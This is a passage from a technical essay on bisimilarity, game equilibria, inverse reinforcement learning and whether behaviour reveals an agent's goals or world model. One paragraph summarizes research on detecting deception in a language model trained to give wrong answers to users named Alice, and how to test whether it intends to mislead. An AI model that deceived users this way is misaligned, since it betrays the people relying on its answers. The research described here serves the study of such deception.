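Left and Right are bisimilar because each combination of actions leads to the same state from both. The quotient construction therefore merges them into one state, Middle. In the merged game, players 1 and 2 reach Middle whenever they choose different letters in the first round, whatever player 3 does. Everything else stays the same. Gutierrez and colleagues note that verification tools routinely merge states this way.

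The merged game has no equilibrium. Player 3's strategy now contains only one action for the second round, because the sequence of states is always the starting state followed by Middle. We can check each way the game might end:

- If p becomes true, player 3 has guessed wrongly about player 1 and would switch to the right guess. If q becomes true, player 3 would do the same for player 2.
- If the players reach Middle and both facts stay false, player 3 has guessed rightly about one of the others. That player would switch to the other letter.
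- If the game ends after the first round, player 3's strategy still contains a guess for Middle. If it is about player 1, player 1 would change letter in the first round to reach Middle and then choose the letter that player 3 does not guess. If it is about player 2, player 2 would do this instead.

Someone always gains by switching. The argument assumes deterministic strategies, so player 3 cannot guess at random.

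### What the merger removes

In the original game, player 3 can tell from the state who switched. Since player 3 does action a in the first round, Left means that player 1 switched and Right means that player 2 did. Player 3 uses this information to prevent the player who switched from benefiting. In the merged game, the state shows only that somebody switched.

The labels (b, a, a) and (a, b, a) still show who did what, so an outside observer who sees them can identify the player who switched in either game. But player 3's strategy can depend only on states. Bisimilarity compares the games for an observer who sees actions and facts but not the system's state. The usual strategies are for players who see the state but not one another's actions.

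Gutierrez and colleagues describe three other notions of strategy, each of which makes bisimilar games agree about equilibria.

The first lets a strategy depend on the actions all players have taken. Bisimilar games allow exactly the same sequences of combined actions, so every strategy for one game is also a strategy for the other and produces the same sequence of actions in both. A player who could gain by switching strategies in one game could gain by the same switch in the other, so the games have the same equilibria. In the merged game, player 3 can again do a′ after (b, a, a) and b after (a, b, a), which restores the equilibrium.

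A strategy of the second kind depends only on which facts have been true so far. Bisimilar games also allow the same sequences of facts, so the same argument applies. But p and q are false in both Left and Right, so player 3 must do the same thing in each, and as a result neither game has an equilibrium.

The third keeps the usual dependence on states, but if two histories have the same length and their states are bisimilar at every step, the strategy must choose the same action after both. Player 3 again has to treat Left and Right alike, so neither game has an equilibrium. This restriction is weaker than requiring strategies to depend only on facts. For example, Middle and the final state where p and q are false contain the same facts, but they are not bisimilar, so a strategy may treat them differently.

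| A strategy can depend on | Equilibrium in the original game? | Equilibrium in the merged game? | Do bisimilar games always agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past states | Yes | No | No |
| All players' past actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past facts | No | No | Yes |
| Past states, with bisimilar histories treated alike | No | No | Yes |

Letting strategies depend on actions instead of states can add equilibria but cannot destroy any. If one player switches strategy while the others keep theirs, that player faces a completely predictable game and so can carry out the best sequence of actions without the extra information. The other players can use the information to respond to the switch. In the example, player 3 is the one who needs to know what happened.

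Gutierrez and colleagues defend the third notion by comparing the players to outside observers who see one another's behaviour but not the system's internal structure. This is the reasoning behind information sets in game theory, which group histories that a player cannot tell apart. But the comparison fits player 3 only if player 3 cannot see the others' actions. An outside observer who could see them would tell (b, a, a) from (a, b, a), even though they lead to bisimilar states.

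For their verification tool, EVE, they chose strategies that depend on past actions. EVE checks whether a game has an equilibrium and whether an LTL formula holds in some or all of its equilibria. EVE's method relies on bisimilar games having the same equilibria.

### When the usual strategies are safe

In a two-player game with LTL goals, merging bisimilar states never changes whether an equilibrium exists, even with the usual strategies. If player 1 misses their goal in an equilibrium, player 2's strategy must prevent that goal whatever player 1 does, since otherwise player 1 would switch strategies. Player 2 doesn't need to work out who switched, because only player 1 could have.

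The proof uses an equilibrium of one game to construct a set of strategies that is an equilibrium of both games. These strategies make the same choice after any two histories that count as the same sequence of states in either game. This case covers many verification problems, which engineers often describe as contests between a system and its environment.

Two players are not enough if their goals depend on actions as well as facts. Gutierrez and colleagues adapt the guessing game to show this. Player 1 can open with a, which immediately gives player 2 what they want, or with b or c, which lead to two different but bisimilar states. Player 2 then guesses player 1's next letter with a, b, a′ or b′, and achieves their goal if the guess is right. If it is wrong, player 1 achieves their goal in two cases:

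- player 1 opened with b and player 2 guessed with a or b;
- player 1 opened with c and player 2 guessed with a′ or b′.

While the two states are separate, player 2 can guess with a′ or b′ after b, and with a or b after c. Player 1 then gains nothing by opening with b or c, so opening with a gives an equilibrium. Once the states are merged, player 2 has to use the same action after b and c. Player 1 can choose the opening that suits this action and then the letter that makes the guess wrong. If player 2 changes the guess, player 1 can switch again, so there is no equilibrium. The merged state does not record the opening move, although player 1's goal depends on it.

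The usual strategies are also safe in iterated Boolean games, with any number of players. In each round of these games, every player chooses values for the true-or-false variables they control. The facts in the next state are exactly those values, so they reveal everyone's actions. Two histories that are bisimilar at every step therefore contain the same actions and are the same history, so a merger cannot hide who switched. If the first round of the three-player game recorded each player's letter as a fact, Left and Right would no longer be bisimilar.

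### Alternating bisimulation

Perhaps the problem is that ordinary bisimulation was not designed for games. In 1998, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, introduced relations that compare what groups of players can bring about. Restated for concurrent games, a relation R is an alternating bisimulation if every pair (s, t) in R meets these conditions, and also meets them with s and t exchanged:

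- the same facts are true in s and t;
- for every group A and every choice of actions by A in s, there is a choice by A in t such that, for every choice by the other players in t, there is a choice by the others in s that makes the two resulting states related by R.

The attacker first chooses actions for the group A in s, and the defender answers with actions for A in t. The attacker then chooses actions for the other players in t, and the defender answers with actions for the other players in s. The roles alternate because the comparison is about what A can achieve whatever the other players do.

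Alternating bisimilarity, unlike strong bisimilarity, does not depend on the names of the actions. If we rename player 1's actions x and y in one copy of a game, the two copies are no longer strongly bisimilar, but they are still alternating bisimilar because player 1 can achieve the same things in both.

The matching logic is ATL*, in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the players in A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the others do. Alur and colleagues proved that, for a fixed group A, the one-way version of their relation holds between two finite systems exactly when the second satisfies every formula about what A can guarantee that the first satisfies. These formulas cannot express that A is unable to guarantee something. An algorithm can check the one-way relation in polynomial time.

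Alternating bisimulation does not solve the equilibrium problem, because it also relates the original three-player game to the merged one. If we relate Left and Right to Middle and every other state to its counterpart, the defender can copy the attacker's actions.

In both games, player 3 can prevent p by always guessing about player 2, and can prevent q by always guessing about player 1. The equilibrium needs one strategy that prevents p if player 1 switches and q if player 2 switches. Two separate ATL* formulas can express the two powers, but they don't require player 3 to use the same strategy for both. Strategy Logic can express this requirement because it names strategies, so one formula can describe what happens when player 3 keeps a particular strategy and either of the others switches. It can express the existence of an equilibrium, so bisimilar games need not satisfy the same Strategy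 Logic formulas under the usual definition of a strategy. They do satisfy the same formulas if strategies depend on past actions or on past facts.

Any equivalence weaker than bisimilarity has the same problem, because it also relates the two games.

### A stricter equivalence

The other possibility is to keep the usual strategies and make the equivalence stricter. Belardinelli, Dima and Murano (2018), in *Bisimulations for Logics of Strategies*, require a single action in one game to match several choices in the other. If Middle is related to both Left and Right, then for any action a player might choose in Left and any action they might choose in Right, the player must have one action in Middle that matches both.

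The two games fail this test. Suppose player 3 chooses a′ in Left and b in Right. Only a guess about player 2 can match a′, because the outcome must depend on player 2's letter and a wrong guess must make q true. Only a guess about player 1 can match b, so no action in Middle matches both a′ and b.

Games that pass the test satisfy the same formulas in a part of Strategy Logic that can express Nash equilibria, so an engineer can safely replace one with the other. But some harmless replacements also fail the test. In an example adapted from Belardinelli and colleagues, a courier, the only player, travels to a customer and then either delivers or refuses. One model has a single road, and the other has two roads that lead to separate but bisimilar states. In the second model, the courier's strategy could be to deliver after one road and refuse after the other. No single action in the first model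 matches both choices, so the games fail the test, although they satisfy the same formulas in that part of the logic.

### What can the players observe?

An engineer deciding whether to merge Left and Right therefore needs to know what player 3 can see. Suppose player 3 is a dispatcher and the other players are couriers who should follow a common schedule. If a log shows the dispatcher which courier broke the schedule, the dispatcher has the information needed to carry out the threat that supports the equilibrium. The model should then include the log among the facts or let strategies depend on past actions. If the dispatcher learns only that someone broke the schedule, the equilibrium in the original game depends on information the dispatcher wouldn't have. The merged game is then the better model, and it is correct that it has no equilibrium.

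Players may also differ in what they see. A courier may know which road they took while the dispatcher knows only that they arrived, so a single rule about which histories count as the same will not suit both. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of alternating bisimulation for players with imperfect information. It preserves formulas of ATL, a simpler relative of ATL*, when strategies can depend only on what each player knows about the current state. The paper applies it to ThreeBallot, a voting protocol, to check whether the protocol resists coercion. Whether a coercer can force a voter to support a particular candidate depends on what the coercer can find out about the vote, so a simplified model of the protocol must give the coercer the same information they would really have.

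## Can two bisimilar agents have different goals?

In the games of the previous section, the modeller wrote each player's goal into the model. Observers usually have no such list and must work out what an agent wants from what it does. If bisimilar agents can have different goals, this can fail even for an observer who knows an agent's entire transition graph. The argument has two premises:

1. If bisimilarity preserves a property, two bisimilar agents either both have it or both lack it.
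2. Two agents can be bisimilar although only one of them has a certain goal.

It follows that bisimilarity does not preserve the property of having that goal.

The first premise is true by definition. If the second is also true, no formula of Hennessy–Milner logic or the μ-calculus can express that an agent has the goal, because bisimilar agents satisfy the same formulas.

Bisimilar agents can also differ in their number of states, as the clocks Tick and Tock showed. But anyone can count the states in a graph, whereas people disagree about what it takes to have a goal. Someone who thinks having a goal just means behaving in a certain way will reject the second premise.

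An obvious test case is a planner, which stores a destination and a map and searches for a route, paired with a lookup table that gives the same action as the planner after every possible history. The two are bisimilar, as explained in an earlier section, but only the planner contains anything that represents the destination. People disagree about whether the table therefore lacks the goal, so it helps to start with two agents that both clearly have goals.

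### A courier who always goes to A

A courier always goes to address A, where a parcel is waiting. The courier may want the parcel, or may just want to be at A. Let x be the message that the parcel is at A and y the message that it is at B. The actions a and b are going to A and going to B, and the task ends on arrival. Here are two such couriers:

Visitor = x.a + y.a

Collector = x.a + y.b

Visitor wants to be at A, and Collector wants the parcel. They are T and U from an earlier section under new names. They are not bisimilar, so they do not support the second premise. Their goals coincide only in the environments tried so far, where the parcel has always been at A.

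*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be trying to mislead them, or may only have learned a habit. Smith and colleagues recommend testing such a model in closely related situations that vary what it has reason to believe, and seeing how its actions change.

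These experiments add new environments, which would let an observer distinguish Visitor from Collector. But the observer can't use them to tell a habit from an intention if both produce the same response in every situation.

Now consider a third courier:

Stubborn = x.a + y.a

Stubborn wants the parcel, like Collector, but believes that every parcel is at A and ignores messages to the contrary. Stubborn and Visitor have the same expression, so they are bisimilar. Their goals and beliefs differ, but the differences cancel out in their behaviour. If each courier is a BDI agent, the parcel is among Stubborn's stored goals but not Visitor's. This case supports the second premise much better.

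So an observer has to assume something about an agent's beliefs to infer its goal from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. That assumption rules out Stubborn. Researchers can also assume a goal and infer beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. They also restricted what the servers' beliefs could look like, and then inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

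### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that an observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy. As a heuristic, they suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

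A constant reward always belongs to the set of rewards consistent with an agent's behaviour, because every policy is optimal when all outcomes are worth the same. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may therefore behave exactly like an agent with a definite goal.

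Less trivial reward functions can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a courier can stay at the depot, which ends the task, or take a road to a gate and go on from there to A or B. The discount is 0.9, so rewards on the second step count for 0.9 of their value. Two couriers, Plain and Staged, earn these rewards:

| | Staying | Depot to gate | Gate to A | Gate to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
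| Staged | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |

Plain earns a total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for going to A, and Staged earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9. Plain earns nothing for going to B, and Staged earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Both therefore go to A, but Plain seems to want to reach A, while Staged seems to like the gate and dislike B.

This is an example of potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with 0 for states where the task has ended, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action x to

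R′(s, x, s′) = R(s, x, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Staged's rewards are the same as Plain's, except that Φ(s) is added on entering a state s and subtracted on leaving it, where Φ is 1 at the gate and 0 elsewhere. Along any route, these changes cancel except for −Φ(start), which the agent's choices cannot affect.

Plain and Staged behave alike here, but they may not if the environment changes. Suppose a flood diverts the road into a ditch, where the task ends. Plain now stays at the depot to earn 0.1. If Staged earns the 0.9 for taking the road, it sets out and ends up in the ditch. If it earns the 0.9 for reaching the gate, it stays at the depot too.

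Two results appear to conflict because they define rewards differently. Rawat and Rust note that equivalent rewards can lead to different predicted behaviour once the environment changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, say that potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every MDP. Rawat and Rust attach rewards to a state and an action, so the shaped reward still contains the old transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, so the shaped reward adjusts when an action leads to a different state.

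With these more flexible rewards, Plain and Staged have the same optimal policy everywhere, but it's doubtful that their goals differ. They are like two firms that make the same profit but record it on different dates. Two reward functions that always lead to the same policy support the second premise only if the difference between them matters for some reason apart from its effect on policy.

Agents with opposite goals can also follow the same policy until their environment changes. Suppose a taxi takes the courier to A or B with probability 0.5 each, and staying at the depot earns 0.2. A courier who earns 1 at A and a courier who earns 1 at B both expect 0.5 from the taxi, so both take it. If the taxi starts going to A nine times in ten, the courier who wants B expects only 0.1 and stays at the depot. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on the next state,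 a policy observed in one environment puts no limit on the expected reward of an action whose outcome probabilities are different in another.

### Learning from noise and from new environments

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its rewards than one that never does. Many methods assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's long-run value and σ measures how noisy the choice is. If a courier goes to A 88% of the time and to B 12%, then A's value exceeds B's by σ × ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2σ. A courier who always went to A would show only that A was at least as good as B.

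Even this does not determine the reward function. With ten states and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can supply the missing ten by choosing any long-run value for each state, and that exactly one reward function then fits the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with showing in 2002 that the rewards that fit a policy differ only by potential shaping.

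Cao and colleagues also show that an observer can determine the reward up to an added constant by seeing policies for it in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discounts. This is useful to economists who want to predict how people would behave under new conditions. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what people would do under a low tax. In a study that Rawat and Rust describe, economists estimated what car owners want and used the estimates to predict their choices under other tax rates.

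### When the planner is also unknown

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps any reward function to a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

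Any reward function is then compatible with any policy, because some planner turns the one into the other. For a courier who always goes to A, these pairs all fit:

- a planner that maximises reward, with a reward of 1 for going to A and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises reward, with a reward of −1 for going to A and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that ignores its reward function and always goes to A, with a reward of 0 for everything.

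Watching the courier in more environments doesn't help. In every environment, a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R choose the same actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair does not work either. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Given any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, we can compute the policy by applying p to R. A few more lines of code can then build any of the three kinds of pair listed above from the policy, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Turning (p, R) into its negative takes two minus signs, so these two pairs are also about equally simple.

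The pair that most people would consider correct for a human is probably more complicated, because it has to specify how far each of the person's choices falls short of what they want. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a correct pair would have to record how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since the correct pair could have the shortest description in a contrived one.

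In practice, people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them.

Still, a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R may not be a convincing example of different goals. One could say that both have the goal of going to A and that one stores the number with its sign reversed. The planner that ignores its reward is a stronger example, because it would go to A whatever its reward function was.

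### A hundred goals and two behaviours

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from the sequence of states that follows. It starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. It measures uncertainty about the goal in bits, so a hundred equally likely goals amount to log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

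Let G be the goal, ξ the observed sequence of states, and Z the behaviour class, which groups together all goals that lead to the same policy. The uncertainty that remains after the observation has two parts:

H(G | ξ) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | ξ)

The term H(G | Z) is goal–policy aliasing, the uncertainty that remains because different goals lead to the same policy. The term H(Z | ξ) is policy–trajectory ambiguity, which arises because different policies can produce the same sequence of states.

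If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, an observer can learn at most one bit about the goal. If 50 goals lead to each behaviour, a perfect observation leaves about 5.64 bits of uncertainty, all of it due to aliasing. If 99 goals lead to one behaviour and a single goal leads to the other, the observer learns only about 0.08 bits on average.

Knowing an agent's whole policy would remove the policy–trajectory ambiguity but not the aliasing, and bisimilar agents with different goals are cases of aliasing. However, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define the behaviour class by the histories that can occur from a given starting state, so Visitor and Collector fall into the same class if the parcel can't leave A and into different classes if it can. Letting the parcel leave A removes the aliasing between them, but no change to the environment can remove the aliasing between Visitor and Stubborn.

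The amount of aliasing depends on the case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with five goals and eight actions. The person always chose the action most likely to achieve the goal. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty, an average of 1.69 remained because of ambiguity and only 0.14 because of aliasing. But each goal was one of the five possible outcomes, so the simulation left out the cases that cause most trouble here, such as wanting the same outcome for different reasons.

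The calculation also assumes that the observer knows which policy goes with which goal. In one example with two goals, an interface delivers the outcome the person wants 90% of the time and no outcome otherwise. A second interface is identical except that it swaps the outcomes, so the person never gets what they want. The observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal from either interface. An observer who did not know about the swap would infer the wrong goal every time an outcome occurred, much like one who mistook a minimiser for a maximiser.

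### Is there anything left to know?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of goals, summarised in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), gives a reason to reject the second premise. On this account, we take the intentional stance when we explain a system by its beliefs and goals, usually because explaining it by its physics or design would be too complicated. Several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid if each predicts its behaviour well.

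On this view, bisimilar agents can't differ in their goals, because any attribution of goals and beliefs that predicts what one will do predicts the other's behaviour equally well. So the lookup table has the goal of reaching A as fully as the planner does. "Wants to be at A" and "wants the parcel and thinks it is always at A" are equally good descriptions of both Visitor and Stubborn.

This answer works well for Plain and Staged, and for the maximiser and the minimiser, where the difference looks like bookkeeping. It works less well for Visitor and Stubborn. Someone who opened both programs and found different entries under "goals" would probably say they had learned what each courier wants. A defender of Dennett could reply that a stored entry counts as a goal only because of what it does, whatever the programmer named it, and that the entries in these two programs lead to the same actions.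 To answer this, a critic has to find something the entries do that the transition graph leaves out.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining agents' internal mechanisms would settle whether their goals differ. They argue that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their reasons is that we can keep dividing a goal more finely, with no rule for where to stop. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Another reason is that different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so a pattern found inside one system may be absent from another.

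They also argue that a goal can depend partly on the outside world. A mouse may be looking for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. If this is right, even two identical programs can have different goals. Suppose two copies of a courier program follow yellow signs, which lead to a bakery in one town and to a post office in another. The copies are bisimilar because they are the same program, but we might say that one is looking for bread and the other for stamps. The second premise would then be true, but inspecting the programs would not reveal the difference. An opponent could reply that both copies just want to follow yellow signs.

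Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be read from a system's internals by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, but these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly. This evidence is weak because a classifier can fail to find information that is there, and because learning to classify data points is very different from wanting something.

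### What does structure add?

Some AI safety researchers take the opposite view, that the inside of an agent is what matters. The essay *Behavior versus structure* treats behaviour as a mathematical function, a set of input-output pairs, and structure as the mechanism that produces them. The expressions x + x and 2x have the same behaviour but different structures, as do the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort. A function has no running time or length of its own, because the algorithms that compute it can differ in both.

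The essay's main argument for studying structure is that structure determines how behaviour generalises. An AI system that has acted like an agent in every test may not on the next input. If we know it contains a goal and a procedure for pursuing that goal, we can expect it to pursue the goal in new situations. This is a good reason to look inside an agent after a limited number of tests, and it applies to Visitor and Collector when the parcel has always been at A. It doesn't apply to bisimilar agents, because they would not differ on any untested input.

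A related open question, often called the agent structure problem, is whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, such as a model of the world, a goal and a search for actions that lead to it. A huge lookup table seems to be a counterexample, but perhaps nobody could produce one without using a planner to fill it in. The conjecture can therefore allow the architecture to be in the table's history instead of in the table itself. Similarly, a digger wasp that repeats a fixed routine could owe its apparent goals to natural selection. A transition graph does not record how an agent came to exist, so bisimilar agents can have different origins. A later section discusses theorems for inferring a world model from sufficiently capable behaviour.

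The clearest remaining difference between bisimilar agents is how they respond to internal changes. Suppose a courier receives one of two orders each day for 30 days, and goes to A on some days, depending on the orders so far. A table with a row for every possible history of orders has more than two billion rows. An engineer can send the planner to C instead of A by changing one stored address, but has to change every row that says A to do the same with the table. Changing a single row affects only what the table does after one history.

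The maximiser and the minimiser also respond differently to the same change. Both store 0 for B, but the maximiser stores 1 for A and the minimiser stores −1. If an engineer adds 2 to the number stored for B, the maximiser switches to B, because 2 is greater than 1, while the minimiser still goes to A, because −1 is less than 2. If someone deletes Stubborn's belief that every parcel is at A, Stubborn may start following the parcel, but Visitor would have no reason to go anywhere other than A.

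A planner p, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, specifies what the agent would do with any reward function, not just the one it has, R. Observing the agent's policy in every environment reveals only p(R), the policy for that one reward function. In practice, an engineer who wanted to learn more about p would have to replace R and observe how the agent behaves.

Congruence does not rule out these differences, because it concerns only larger systems that interact with the agents through their actions, and an engineer who edits an agent's memory does not interact with it that way.

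Someone who accepts Dennett's view can accept all of this and add that a good attribution should also predict how an agent responds to editing. If we then add the edits to the transition system as actions, the planner and the table are no longer bisimilar, so they are no longer an example of the second premise. But the edits have to make sense for both agents. An engineer can "change the stored destination" in the planner, but the table has no stored destination. "Flip the tenth bit of memory" applies to both, but even two copies of the same planner could respond differently if they arranged their memory differently. So the modeller has to decide which internal changes are relevant to goals.

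### Writing beliefs and goals into the labels

A modeller who wants bisimilarity to take account of beliefs and goals can add them to the transition system. Logicians have long done this for beliefs. In an epistemic model, each state is a way the world might be, with a list of the facts true in it. An arrow labelled c from s to t means that, in s, agent c considers t possible, not that an action leads from s to t.

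van Eijck (2006), in *Bisimulation*, defines bisimulation for these models in the same way as for games, with each agent's arrows in place of the players' actions. The formula [c]φ now means that c knows φ, or believes it, depending on how the modeller reads the arrows. It is true in a state if φ is true in every state that c considers possible there. Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas, by the same induction as for Hennessy–Milner logic.

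We can use these arrows to distinguish Visitor from Stubborn. In the state where the parcel is at B and both couriers have received the message y, Visitor's arrows lead only to states where the parcel is at B, assuming that Visitor believes the message, while Stubborn's lead only to states where it is at A. The formula "c believes that the parcel is at A" is therefore true of Stubborn and false of Visitor. We can represent goals in the same way, with arrows to the outcomes that would satisfy each courier. Visitor's would lead to every outcome in which the courier is at A, and Stubborn's to every outcome in which the courier has the parcel.

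The couriers now differ because the modeller drew different arrows. Nothing in their actions required this, and the model would fit their behaviour just as well if the two sets of arrows were swapped. The same is true of bisimulation for MDPs when it compares rewards, since the modeller supplies the rewards.

The modeller also chooses which facts to include in an epistemic model, and this choice can change how many distinct situations the model contains. In one of van Eijck's examples, the same fact is true in all eleven states of a model, and none of the three agents can tell any of the states apart. Merging bisimilar states leaves a single state. If the modeller makes a different fact true in one of the eleven, merging leaves two.

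Such labels are informative when somebody has independently checked what they record. For a BDI agent, the modeller can copy them from the program's lists of beliefs and goals. For a person, they might come from an interview, and for a neural network, from some method of reading its internal states, if a reliable one exists. In each case, the evidence about the goal comes from the source of the labels, not from the bisimulation check.

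Even a modeller who can read an agent's reward function has to decide how finely to label goals. If the label is the exact function, a courier who earns 2 for arriving at A has a different goal from one who earns 1, although few people would say that they want different things. If the label is the policy the agent follows in every environment, the two couriers share a label, but so do Visitor and Stubborn, and so do the planner and the table.

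## What can behaviour prove about an agent's inside?

Labelling an agent's states with beliefs and goals requires evidence. Several recent theorems show that behaviour can provide this evidence for one kind of belief. If an agent succeeds at enough different tasks, an observer can work out from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Researchers call a table of these probabilities a world model, because an agent could use it to predict the consequences of its actions and to plan.

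### Extracting a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one of these theorems. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state and acts deterministically.

The agent also receives a goal as an input. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a gate and then finding it open on the next step, or a choice between several sequences. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal with at most n sub-goals in a row, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best any policy could achieve.

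Suppose a courier can ring the bell at a locked gate, which opens with an unknown probability p and then closes again. An observer gives the courier this goal:

- start with action L, then ring 100 times, with the gate opening at most k times; or
- start with action R, then ring 100 times, with the gate opening more than k times.

L and R can be any two actions, since they only mark the courier's choice. The courier cannot influence how often the gate opens, so a competent courier picks the likelier option. The observer repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If p is 0.7, a perfect courier starts with R for every k up to 69 and with L from 70 onwards. The switch comes at the median number of openings, and dividing that number by 100 gives an estimate of p, here about 0.7. The observer needs only the courier's first action for each goal and doesn't have to see the gate.

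The same method works for every state, action and outcome. If the true probability is p and the estimate is p̂, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is perfect and 0.21 if its failure rate is 0.9. With n = 10,001, even the second agent gives an estimate within about 0.02 of p. Over thousands of rings, the share of openings is almost certain to be close to p. One option is then much more likely than the other unless k is near the switching point, and choosing the unlikely one would exceed even a generous limit on failure. The bound is less useful for rare outcomes, because an agent can be competent without knowing whether something happens once in a million attempts or never.

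Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The average error was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as more training data let the agents achieve longer goals.

### Goals for the next step only

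Goals that the agent must achieve on its next step do not require a world model. Suppose that ringing opens the gate with probability p and no other action ever opens it. A courier who must open the gate on the next step should ring whether p is 0.01 or 0.99, so nobody can work out p from that choice. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy optimal only for such goals gives no bound on any transition probability.

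A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without predicting anything, as Nayebi explains in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026). It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a successful controller of a system must be a model of that system, but by their definition even a policy of always taking the same action can count as a model.

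In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines someone connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the room gets colder, the thermostat now cools it further. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to keep track of what its actions do.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below 1/2. The limit comes from using either-or questions. A courier who tosses a fair coin between L and R succeeds half the time whatever k is. That is at least half the best possible probability, so the courier's failure rate on these goals is at most 1/2, yet nothing about the gate can be learned from the choices. For p = 0.7, 100 rings and a failure rate of 0.2, the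 estimate is within about 0.08 of p.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. A goal such as "the gate opens at most 50 times out of 100" contains an enormous number of alternatives, one for each sequence that satisfies it. For deterministic agents, goals with two alternatives are enough, a certain number of openings in a row or a certain number of failures in a row. If the gate opens with probability p = 0.7, three openings in a row have probability 0.343, four have probability 0.240, and a single failure has probability 0.3. A perfect courier therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. We can infer from these two choices that p lies between 0.68 and 0.73. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

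The result for random agents still holds if the agent cannot see the current state. A blindfolded courier who takes actions at random will eventually ring the bell 100 times, and the goals have no deadline, so the only decision that matters is the first one, between L and R. But the goals refer to the true state of the gate, so the courier can achieve one without noticing, and must know how often the unseen gate opens to choose well. Cifuentes finds this somewhat counterintuitive. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world, and nobody has yet worked out which probabilities an observer could then recover.

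### Bets and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids this difficulty by asking what an agent must know about its own future observations. In a typical test, the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain sequence of actions. Let p be the probability that it does, and let m be the distance of p from 1/2. The agent's regret is 1 minus its probability of winning divided by the best possible probability. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, then

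regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

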